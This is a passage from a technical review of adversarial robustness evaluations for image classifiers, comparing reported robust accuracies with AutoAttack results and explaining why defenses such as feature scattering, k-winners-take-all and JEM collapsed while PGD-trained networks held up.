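The two groups differ sharply, but the second was chosen for its large drops, so the table doesn't show that every other kind of defense fails. Several other defenses had only small drops. A network that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained against a one-step attack, which takes much less computation than PGD, lost only 2.85 points. Two networks by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who penalized curvature in the loss function instead of training on adversarial examples, lost 2.90 and 2.60.

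"Collapse" also covers quite different outcomes. Six of the 13 models with large drops ended at about 1% accuracy under attack or less, little better than an undefended network. The other seven kept between 18.5% and 43.5%. Feature scattering lost 24 points but still classified more than a third of the images correctly under attack, so it did provide real robustness, though less than the plain PGD training it had apparently beaten.

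### Cases that don't fit neatly

Adversarial training did not always prevent a large drop. Pang and colleagues also combined their 2020 defense, which replaces the usual training loss, with adversarial training. That network's robust accuracy fell 11.52 points, from 55.0% to 43.48%. This was half a point below the model of Mądry and colleagues, so the new loss added no visible robustness. An earlier defense by Pang and colleagues, which combines several networks trained to disagree with one another, fell from above 30% to about 1% or less at the smaller budget of ε = 0.02, both with and without adversarial training.

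The PGD-trained models lost more robust accuracy on harder datasets. Engstrom and colleagues' two ImageNet models lost 5.78 points against ℓ∞ changes and 6.79 against ℓ2 changes. These losses were 17% and 19% of the models' reported robust accuracy, compared with 6% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. The ImageNet AutoAttack figures come from only 1,000 test images and have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ImageNet losses.

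The largest loss among plainly PGD-trained models was 9.15 points, for Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, which went from 28.1% to 18.95%. Much of it may come from a mix-up between two versions of the network. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through PGD training and then declines, an effect they call robust overfitting. For CIFAR-100 they give these figures:

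| Version of the network | Unaltered images | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Best during training | 52.7% | 28.1% |
| End of training | 54.1% | 21.4% |

The reported 28.1% comes from the best version of the network. The network that Croce and Hein attacked classified 53.83% of unaltered images correctly and 20.57% under APGD on cross-entropy, which fits the version from the end of training much better. If that is the version they attacked, the drop for the same version is about 2.5 points, and training for too long accounts for the other 6.7.

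Models with a random component did worse overall. All nine evaluations lowered the reported figure, seven of them by more than 10 points:

| Defense | ε | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with random noise | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% | 5.9 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| ME-Net alone | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
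| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 13.4 |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% | 24.6 |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% | 21.6 |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% | 8.2 |

Six of the nine rows concern one defense, JEM, with different settings and budgets, so the nine failures are not independent. Croce and Hein found that JEM's randomness mattered little, so they attacked JEM-0 as if it were deterministic and reused the resulting images on the other two versions. They also had to estimate JEM's reported figures, because its paper gave robust accuracy only as curves. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 26.3% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, less than the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept with adversarial training alone.

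### What a drop measures

A drop is the difference between a model's scores on two tests. It can be large because the model had an unusual weakness or because the first test was poor, and it can be small because the first test was good.

Qin and colleagues' model was the one exception to the general fall in robust accuracy, with a reported figure of 52.81% and an AutoAttack figure of 52.84%. Qin and colleagues had already tested it with a form of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, so AutoAttack had almost no room to lower the figure further. An image that survived every restart took 36,000 iterations, or 72,000 passes through the network. AutoAttack nearly matched the result with about 9,700 passes, less than a seventh as many.

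Alayrac and colleagues had also tested their model with a strong attack, MultiTargeted, which was a forerunner of targeted APGD. They had found it significantly stronger than a compute-heavy PGD attack with random restarts. Their model lost only 0.27 points in the re-evaluation.

One way to separate the model from its original test is to give every model the same first test. Croce and Hein's results for APGD on cross-entropy can serve as one:

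| Model | Reported | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Drop from reported figure | Drop from cross-entropy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% | −0.03 | 2.86 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30% | 60.17% | 56.03% | 0.27 | 4.14 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 57.00% | 53.42% | 4.58 | 3.58 |
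| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 40.22% | 2.95 | 39.45 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.26% | 15.24 | 1.80 |

The drop rises from a fraction of a point to more than four points for Alayrac and colleagues' model, while it falls to less than one point for Mądry and colleagues' model.

The model of Atzmon and colleagues had a drop of 2.95 percentage points, similar to that of a PGD-trained network. But APGD on cross-entropy lowers its accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, even though most of those images have adversarial examples within the budget. The paper must have used a test that found more of these examples, because testing with cross-entropy alone would have given the model one of the largest drops in the study.

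By contrast, Chan and colleagues' defense lost 15 points, and a single run of APGD on the ordinary loss accounts for nearly all of them. Either the original test was too weak, or the network Croce and Hein tested differed from the original, since this was one of the three they retrained.

When all the models are given the same first test, the gap between the groups widens. The seven PGD-trained models and variants in the earlier table lose between 0.7 and 4.1 points from their cross-entropy figures, while feature scattering loses 27.8, the second bilateral network 42.7 and Pang and colleagues' network 89.5. So more careful testing by people who used PGD training can't explain the gap.

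Croce and Hein warn that a reported figure may come from part of the test set, or from a different network trained with the same defense. These differences can also contribute to a drop, so a drop of a point or two is weak evidence about any one model.

### Changes in the ranking

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at exactly ε = 8/255. Ranking them first by their reported figures and then by AutoAttack gives two very different lists. Some of the changes are:

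| Model | Place by reported figure | Place under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral training, second network | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 3 | 1 |
| Rice and colleagues | 6 | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 7 | 3 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 9 | 2 |
| Qin and colleagues | 13 | 5 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 17 | 10 |

The two defenses with the highest reported figures fell into the bottom half of the ranking. Mądry and colleagues' network, the oldest of the eight, lost three points but rose seven places, because seven models with higher reported figures proved less robust. The published figures were therefore probably a poor basis for choosing a defense in early 2020.

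Small drops in accuracy can also change the ranking. Rice and colleagues reported 58% robust accuracy for their model, Hendrycks and colleagues 57.4%, and Alayrac and colleagues 56.30%. AutoAttack reversed the order, with 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03% respectively. Each model lost less than five points, but the reported figures were less than two points apart, so differences in the original tests were enough to decide the order.

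Two networks lower in the ranking also switched places. Shafahi and colleagues' network led Wong, Rice and Kolter's by 0.13 points in the reported figures but trailed it by 1.74 points under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack makes comparisons between networks fairer, but it does not isolate the effect of the training method. The networks also differ in size, training data and length of training, and there is usually only one per method. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

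### Early stopping and later variants

Rice and colleagues had repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and found that accuracy under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The network kept improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. TRADES, whose reported 56.6% had looked like a clear advance, also fell to about 49% when they trained it to the end. Rice and colleagues concluded from these tests that stopping PGD training early could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements to it.

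The stopping point was mostly chosen using test results, which could have made the method look better than it was. Choosing it with 1,000 held-back training images instead gave 53.1% on a smaller network, compared with 53.3% using test results, so the choice made little difference.

The AutoAttack results broadly support their conclusion. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained without extra data, Rice and colleagues' network came first with 53.42%, followed by TRADES with 53.08% and Qin and colleagues' with 52.84%. The three models that ranked above it had all used extra data, which is consistent with Rice and colleagues' finding that adding unlabeled images was the only technique that clearly improved on early stopping.

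However, the support for the comparison with TRADES is weaker than it looks. Rice and colleagues' network led TRADES by 1.7 points under APGD on cross-entropy, but by only 0.3 under the full ensemble. Their network was also twice as wide, and they had found that wider networks are more robust, so TRADES might well have come out ahead on networks of equal size. Croce and Hein also did not test the effect of early stopping directly, because they did not compare an early and a late version of the same network.

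Later in 2020, adversarial weight perturbation reached 56.17% without extra data on a network the same size as the TRADES one. Early stopping had matched the methods of its day, but this result showed that better training could still improve on it.

Other variants fared worse. MART, which gives more weight in training to images the network misclassifies, had a reported robust accuracy of 65.04%, 2.5 points above the 62.5% reported for Carmon and colleagues' model. Both models used extra data and the same architecture. In the AutoAttack results that Croce and Hein added to their repository, MART's robust accuracy was 56.29%, 3.2 points below the 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' model.

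GAIRAT, from 2021, gives more weight to images that are easy to push across the decision boundary. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' model, which also used extra data and the same architecture. GAIRAT was tested with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.031, so its 0.11-point lead doesn't show that it is more robust. On this evidence, neither way of reweighting the images improved on Carmon and colleagues' result.

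The drop from reported to AutoAttack accuracy also became less useful as a measure in the repository. Seven of its 44 CIFAR-10 entries for ℓ∞ have identical reported and AutoAttack figures, presumably because the researchers had run AutoAttack themselves. But there were still new collapses, such as Jin and Rinard's defense, which fell from a reported 71.22% to 1.35%.

### Other broad tests from the same period

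Like Croce and Hein, two other groups tested many defenses at once. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses, building an attack by hand for each. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors of DeepSec, an earlier platform. Their appendix cites criticism that DeepSec had tested defenses with images made to fool undefended networks, and had averaged results over attacks instead of looking at the worst case. Dong and colleagues attacked each model directly, used the original code and weights, and replaced missing or random gradients with usable approximations. They gave every defense the same attack settings.

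Four of their CIFAR-10 models show why a single attack is a poor guide. The figures are accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | Diverse ensemble | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 56.0% | 60.9% | 56.0% | 29.0% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 48.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| NES, using scores only | 65.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
| NAttack, using scores only | 48.6% | 55.8% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

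The diverse ensemble, the 2019 defense by Pang and colleagues, ties with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under a single gradient step, but keeps a quarter as much accuracy as that network under repeated steps. The model with random noise ranks first under NES, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, because the noise makes those estimates inaccurate. It falls far behind both PGD-trained networks under a gradient attack that averages out the randomness.

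Dong and colleagues reached the same broad conclusion as Croce and Hein, that the most robust models came from PGD-based adversarial training. This also held for the ImageNet models. The two groups used largely different attacks, so their agreement lends the conclusion some support. AutoAttack was the stronger test. The lowest figures in Dong and colleagues' table are 48.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 55.8% for TRADES, while AutoAttack gave 44.04% and 53.08%.

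Dong and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget, which Croce and Hein mostly left at each paper's own value. TRADES was more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. Both budgets are larger than the 8/255 (about 0.031) that the two models were designed for. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, since the ranking of models at 8/255 may not hold at other values.

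## Why did many other defenses collapse?

Every large drop in accuracy means that AutoAttack found adversarial examples that the original attacks missed. Those attacks failed on some models because the gradient was zero, and on others because it led them away from the adversarial examples. One network's output changed so abruptly that its gradient was useless to the attack, and several models gave a different gradient each time it was computed.

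Croce and Hein list the result of each attack separately, which often makes it possible to tell these cases apart. The table gives robust accuracy for four unusual defenses and, for comparison, a PGD-trained network:

| Defense | Trouble with the gradient | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | none known | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
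| Boundary training | rounds to zero | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Fixed class centers | rounds to zero | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Feature scattering | leads the wrong way | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | holds only over tiny distances | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

### Gradients that round to zero

*Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest example. For each training image, its method finds a point on the decision boundary and adjusts the network's weights to push that point farther from the image. The larger CIFAR-10 network classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, it still classified 79.74% correctly, compared with about 50% for PGD training and 53% for TRADES on the same architecture.

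While revising their paper, Atzmon and colleagues tried PGD on the margin loss, and accuracy fell to 43.17%. They reported this lower figure, so AutoAttack reduced it only slightly. They attributed the drop to the large gradients that their training creates at the decision boundary. That makes sense, because logits that change very steeply at the boundary give the true class a large lead only a short distance inside it. The cross-entropy gradient there is then too small for the computer to represent.

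Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale by dividing this network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing all the logits by the same number changes no prediction, so all four versions have the same true robust accuracy. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy against each version, using 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry in the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD found few adversarial examples. Shrinking the logits alone made PGD work again and gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

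Their comparison of step sizes also suggests that the attacks had no direction to step in on this network, since changing the step size made no difference. Six versions of PGD, plus APGD, all using cross-entropy and five restarts, each left the network with exactly 78.94% accuracy. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, the same seven attacks differed by up to 1.9 points.

Results in Atzmon and colleagues' own appendix also suggested that PGD overstated their network's robustness. On MNIST, the network was 99.23% accurate under cross-entropy PGD but less than 98% accurate on images made to fool two other robust networks. PGD has full access to the network it attacks, so it should have lowered accuracy at least as much as images made without that access.

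Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, ran into the same problem with a different training loss. They fixed a center $\mu_i$ for each class in advance and trained the network to place each image's features $f$, its internal representation of the image, close to the center for the correct class $y$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f - \mu_y\|^2$$

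All the centers have length 10, and the angles between them are as wide as possible, so with ten classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/9. Scoring each class by the dot product of the features with its center gives the same probabilities as scoring by half the squared distance. With dot products, an image whose features lie exactly on the right center scores 100 for its own class and about −11 for every other. That lead of 111 gives each wrong class a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸, which single precision rounds to zero. Real features only come near their centers, but the better the training works, the closer the network gets to this situation.

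APGD on cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 93.52% to 89.48%, while targeted DLR and FAB each lowered it to zero. Plain PGD on the margin loss alone would have exposed the defense, since it left less than 2% accuracy at every step size Croce and Hein tried.

Pang and colleagues used an adaptive version of PGD that, instead of relying on cross-entropy, either pushed the features away from the correct center or pulled them toward a wrong one. On a 32-layer network, 50 steps left accuracies of 24.8% and 26.6%, and they found that 100 or 200 steps gave much the same result. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores at random nearby points. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.0% as they raised the number of points from 128 to 8,192. They took this fall toward the PGD figure as evidence that the network did not mask its gradients.

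The two attacks roughly agreed because both missed many of the same adversarial examples. One likely weakness is the untargeted objective, since features can move far from the correct center without getting closer to any other center. Even an adaptive attack that runs until it stops improving can miss adversarial examples if it optimizes the wrong objective.

### Training on easier examples

PGD training looks for the change that hurts the model most. Several defenses with large drops trained on something else:

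- Feature scattering, from Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, perturbs a group of images together so that their features spread away from those of the unaltered images. It ignores the labels. Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid label leaking, in which a perturbation made using the correct label gives that label away to the network.
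- Adversarial interpolation moves each image toward another one and adjusts the label to match.
- Sensible adversarial training stops perturbing an image once the loss passes a threshold, for example when the probability of the correct class has fallen to 0.7.
- Bilateral adversarial training changes the labels as well as the images.

A network that has never seen the worst permitted changes has no particular reason to resist them. That would explain why these defenses ended up less robust than the model of Mądry and colleagues, but not why the usual attack made them look much more robust. Croce and Hein's results for APGD with different losses help here. The untargeted attacks had five restarts each:

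| Defense | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 62.03% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69.36% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 54.80% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 57.19% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 67.77% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
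| Mądry and colleagues | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

The gradients of these networks had not vanished, since APGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy on feature scattering from 89.98% to 62.03% before it stalled. The scale of the logits also doesn't explain much of the problem for adversarial interpolation, because the margin loss, which is not affected by vanishing probabilities, still left accuracy at about 64%.

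Targeting one class at a time then lowered the accuracy of feature scattering by another 12 points, compared with less than 2 for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, explain that an untargeted attack can fail if its first steps head for a class whose boundary lies outside the perturbation budget, even when another class's boundary is within reach in a different direction. Random restarts help a little. A targeted attack tries each class in turn, so it doesn't depend on a lucky start.

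### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers a more specific explanation. An attack on the margin loss is designed to raise the highest wrong-class logit and lower the true-class logit, so its gradient is the sum of one part for each goal. If the two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger part, even when the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

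Suppose raising a pixel value by one unit lowers the true-class logit by 3 and a rival class's logit by 1. The margin loss rises by 2, so the attack raises the pixel. If the true-class logit soon stops falling, the attack ends at the edge of the budget with the image still correctly classified. Lowering the pixel would have raised both logits at first, but the rival's might have kept rising and overtaken the true class's.

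Ma and colleagues looked for this pattern by running PGD on each half of the margin loss separately, either raising the wrong-class logit or lowering the true-class logit. Dropping half of the loss should weaken an attack, and it did on an ordinary PGD-trained network. But on feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, bilateral training and sensible adversarial training, PGD worked better when it only raised the wrong-class logit than when it used the full margin loss. Cross-entropy PGD did about as well as PGD that only lowered the true-class logit, which suggests that the true-class term dominated the attack. On one image, the attack could succeed only by moving in a direction that initially made the network more confident in the correct class.

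The margin decomposition attack is built around this idea. The first 20 of its 100 steps use one part of the loss, alternating between the two parts from one restart to the next, and the other 80 use the full margin loss. It reduced the robust accuracy of feature scattering to 42.16%, compared with 69.35% under PGD, and that of adversarial interpolation to 45.07%, compared with 73.05%.

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training all use label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues suspected of causing the imbalance. Label smoothing takes some of the weight off the correct class in the training target and spreads it evenly over the others. The network learns to give all the wrong classes similar scores, so those scores respond only weakly to changes in the image. To test this, Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without label smoothing:

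| Training | One gradient step | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD with label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing made an undefended network look 11 points more robust under PGD and a PGD-trained network look 6 points more robust, but neither was any more robust under the stronger attack.

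This is good evidence that label smoothing can inflate a PGD figure, but it probably doesn't fully explain feature scattering's collapse. On the PGD-trained network with label smoothing, the results of the two attacks differ by less than 7 points, compared with 27 on feature scattering. Label smoothing also barely reduced that network's real robustness, so it doesn't explain why feature scattering ended up at 36.64%. The easier training examples seem a more likely cause, though neither group ran an experiment that separates the two.

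These defenses also show that passing the standard checks for gradient masking proves little. Ma and colleagues tested four of them, including feature scattering, for the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had proposed, and found none. PGD beat the one-step attack on all four defenses, and it succeeded on every image when the perturbation size was unlimited. Neither adversarial images transferred from other networks nor SPSA did better than PGD. Trying 100,000 random changes to each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed produced no adversarial examples.

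More computation hardly strengthened the attack either. Using 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered the measured robust accuracy of feature scattering from 68.64% to 64.10%, and adding momentum to the attack raised the figure to 70.79%. An evaluator could have run all of these tests in good faith and still overstated the defense's robustness by more than 25 points.

AutoAttack's targeted attacks overcame most of the imbalance even though no one had diagnosed it. When Ma and colleagues combined margin decomposition with targeting, they lowered feature scattering's robust accuracy by only 0.57 points more than targeted DLR did. Their idea explains well why ordinary PGD failed, but it changes AutoAttack's results on these defenses very little.

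### A network whose output jumps

Xiao and colleagues designed the k-winners-take-all defense to disrupt gradients. Each layer passes on only its $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. For example, if $k$ is 2 and a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.20, it passes on 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle values, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0 instead, and later layers receive a quite different signal.

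In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted how this affects the margin between the logits as they changed an image in a random direction by up to 0.1%. Even over this short distance, the margin repeatedly stayed flat and then jumped to a new level. The gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on, so it can't be used to predict the next jump. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

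The original evaluation used gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Xiao and colleagues also attacked an independently trained copy of the network and transferred the images to the original, which they considered the strongest test that doesn't use the target's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because transferred images often fail when two networks with the same architecture differ a great deal internally, as they can.

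FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly, because it estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the local slope, which is uninformative in this network. Targeted APGD lowered accuracy to 32.34%, well below the reported 52.4%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44% without using gradients. Square Attack changes whole patches by as much as the budget allows, so jumps in the network's output every thousandth of the pixel range don't disrupt its search.

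Croce and Hein reran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of 5,000 queries and one restart, and accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. AutoAttack's 18.50% therefore overstates this defense's robustness. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand for this defense lowered accuracy even further.

### Models with a random component

If a model makes random choices while it classifies, its gradient changes from one computation to the next, and an attacker who follows a single gradient is partly following noise. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average several gradients computed at the same point, each with a fresh draw of the model's randomness. Croce and Hein used 20 draws. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, and averaging makes that sign more reliable. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value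 is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 20 draws then reduces the chance of getting the wrong sign from about 31% to about 1%.

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. For the version with adversarial training, APGD on cross-entropy with averaged gradients lowered robust accuracy from the reported 52.8% to 30.1%. APGD on untargeted DLR, the only other attack Croce and Hein ran on it, lowered it by another 4 points.

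JEM, a classifier that also learns to model the images themselves, can adjust an image in a number of random steps before classifying it. JEM-0 takes no steps and JEM-10 takes ten. At ε = 8/255, JEM-10's reported robust accuracy was about 28 points higher than JEM-0's. The gap was less than 4 points when Croce and Hein tested JEM-10 on the adversarial images they had made for JEM-0, so the random steps had mostly made the network harder to attack directly.

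Cross-entropy was the better loss in all nine randomized evaluations, but not on most of the deterministic defenses whose accuracy dropped sharply. Croce and Hein explain that maximizing this loss keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which moves the image well past the decision boundary. FAB stops at the boundary, and it left JEM-10 with 63.07% accuracy.

Averaging over five runs, as Croce and Hein did, may still overstate the robustness of a randomized defense. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different randomized classifier and found that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the model misclassified it.

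### Masking on top of adversarial training

Some of these defenses also have a version with adversarial training, which can be compared with adversarial training alone to see what the defense adds. Pang and colleagues trained a network with their fixed centers against ten-step PGD and reported 55.0% accuracy under their own 50-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary cross-entropy and the same kind of adversarial training reached 53.9%, so the claimed gain was about one point.

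AutoAttack lowered the network's robust accuracy from 55.0% to 43.5%, about level with Mądry and colleagues' network. The separate attacks suggest gradient masking, since accuracy was 57.07% under APGD with cross-entropy but 43.50% under APGD with targeted DLR. Adversarial training had made the network more robust, but the unusual loss made that robustness look greater than it was.

Masking probably accounts for only about seven to nine of the 11.5 lost points, because PGD-trained networks and close variants on CIFAR-10 mostly lost between 2.5 and 4.6 points from their reported figures. The comparison with Mądry and colleagues' network is also rough, because that network is much larger. Testing Pang and colleagues' own cross-entropy network with AutoAttack would give a fairer comparison, but Croce and Hein did not do this.

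Pang and colleagues' results also contained a warning sign. They trained another pair of networks against targeted PGD and tested them at twice the usual attack budget. The cross-entropy network's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, as expected, but the accuracy of the network with fixed centers fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%. Few models lose so little when the attacker's budget doubles, so it is more likely that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

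In other cases the extra component reduced robustness. ME-Net with adversarial training was far less robust than adversarial training alone, and so was k-winners-take-all. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several of the defenses they studied. As with thermometer encoding, if the defense prevents the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them, so masking can both lower robustness and conceal the loss.

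### Is the gap between two losses a usable warning sign?

Many of these failures show up as a large gap between APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on targeted DLR. For the PGD-trained networks and close variants on CIFAR-10 compared earlier, the gap runs from 0.5 to 3.9 points. Croce and Hein's figures for all 49 deterministic models allow a simple check of whether a larger gap goes with a large drop:

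| Gap between the two losses | Models | Models that lost more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 points | 9 | 8 |
| 5 to 10 points | 3 | 2 |
| Under 5 points | 37 | 3 |

Atzmon and colleagues' model is the only one with a gap of more than 10 points and no large drop, and its gradients did vanish. The three defenses with a large drop but a small gap had already fallen to about 5% accuracy or less under cross-entropy alone, so the problem was visible without a second loss. A gap threshold of 5 points would have caught every other collapse among the deterministic models, which is impressive, although the threshold comes from the same data.

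The size of the gap is less informative. For k-winners-take-all it is under 8 points, although Square Attack lowered accuracy by another 12 points compared with targeted DLR. A gap shows that the cross-entropy test is unreliable, but the model may still be robust. Ma and colleagues' PGD-trained network with label smoothing had a similar gap, of 6.6 points between PGD and margin decomposition, and was as robust as the same network without smoothing.

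The check fails altogether on randomized models, where untargeted DLR was the weaker loss every time and a 38-point collapse produced no warning. It also can't detect a defense that weakens both losses equally, because both depend on the same network's gradients. A large gap is good reason to discard the cross-entropy figure, but an evaluator who sees a small gap still needs a gradient-free attack.

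## Why did models trained against projected gradient descent hold up?

The small drops in accuracy under AutoAttack suggest that PGD training mostly made networks robust rather than causing them to mask their gradients. The simplest explanation for the small drops is that the networks had already faced strong attacks before AutoAttack existed.

### Years on public leaderboards

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They ranked the attacks on public leaderboards, and TRADES later had one too. Gowal and colleagues recorded how far attackers had got on CIFAR-10 by 2019:

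| Attack | Network of Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| PGD figure listed on the leaderboard | 45.21% | 56.53% |
| FAB | 44.51% | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted combined with PGD | 44.03% | 53.07% |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 44.04% | 53.08% |

The combined attack by Gowal and colleagues took up to 200,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack matched it with far less computation but did not lower either figure further. The 2020 re-evaluation showed drops of about three points because Croce and Hein compared their results with the higher reported figures, not with those from the best known attacks.

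This explains why AutoAttack found nothing new on these two networks, but not why earlier attackers had found so little. About two years of open competition lowered the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.2 points, while most of the defenses that collapsed lost more than 20 points in a single re-evaluation.

### Similar losses from many starting points

Mądry and colleagues' own explanation was that the attacker's problem is easier than it looks. The loss has many separate peaks within the threat model, so a search that climbs the nearest peak could easily end at a low one. To see how often this happens, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images until the loss leveled off. The final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, with no outliers.

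The runs found more than one peak, and the peaks were about as far apart as one would expect random points in the threat model to be. The loss dipped along the line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

If nearly all the peaks in the loss are equally high, one run of PGD is about as good as 100,000, and it is reasonable to train on whichever adversarial example that run finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

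The experiment doesn't show what is special about PGD training, because the losses were just as concentrated on networks with ordinary training, although the peaks were much lower on the PGD-trained networks. Agreement between restarts also can't rule out isolated peaks that following the gradient doesn't reach, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Feature scattering held up against a hundred restarts but not against targeted attacks, which shows that this risk is real.

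### A gap in the theory

Finding the worst adversarial example is only half of the training problem. Training on that example must also lower the highest loss anywhere in the threat model. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, to argue that it does. Write the worst-case loss for one image as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights θ move in a direction $h$:

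$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every change δ that attains the highest loss. If there is only one such change, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of the loss at that point. A small training step on that one adversarial example then lowers the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds local peaks that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local peak is the highest point of some smaller region, so training on it still makes progress there. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still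 requires a truly optimal adversarial example. If the example isn't optimal, the computed direction can be zero, and training stalls.

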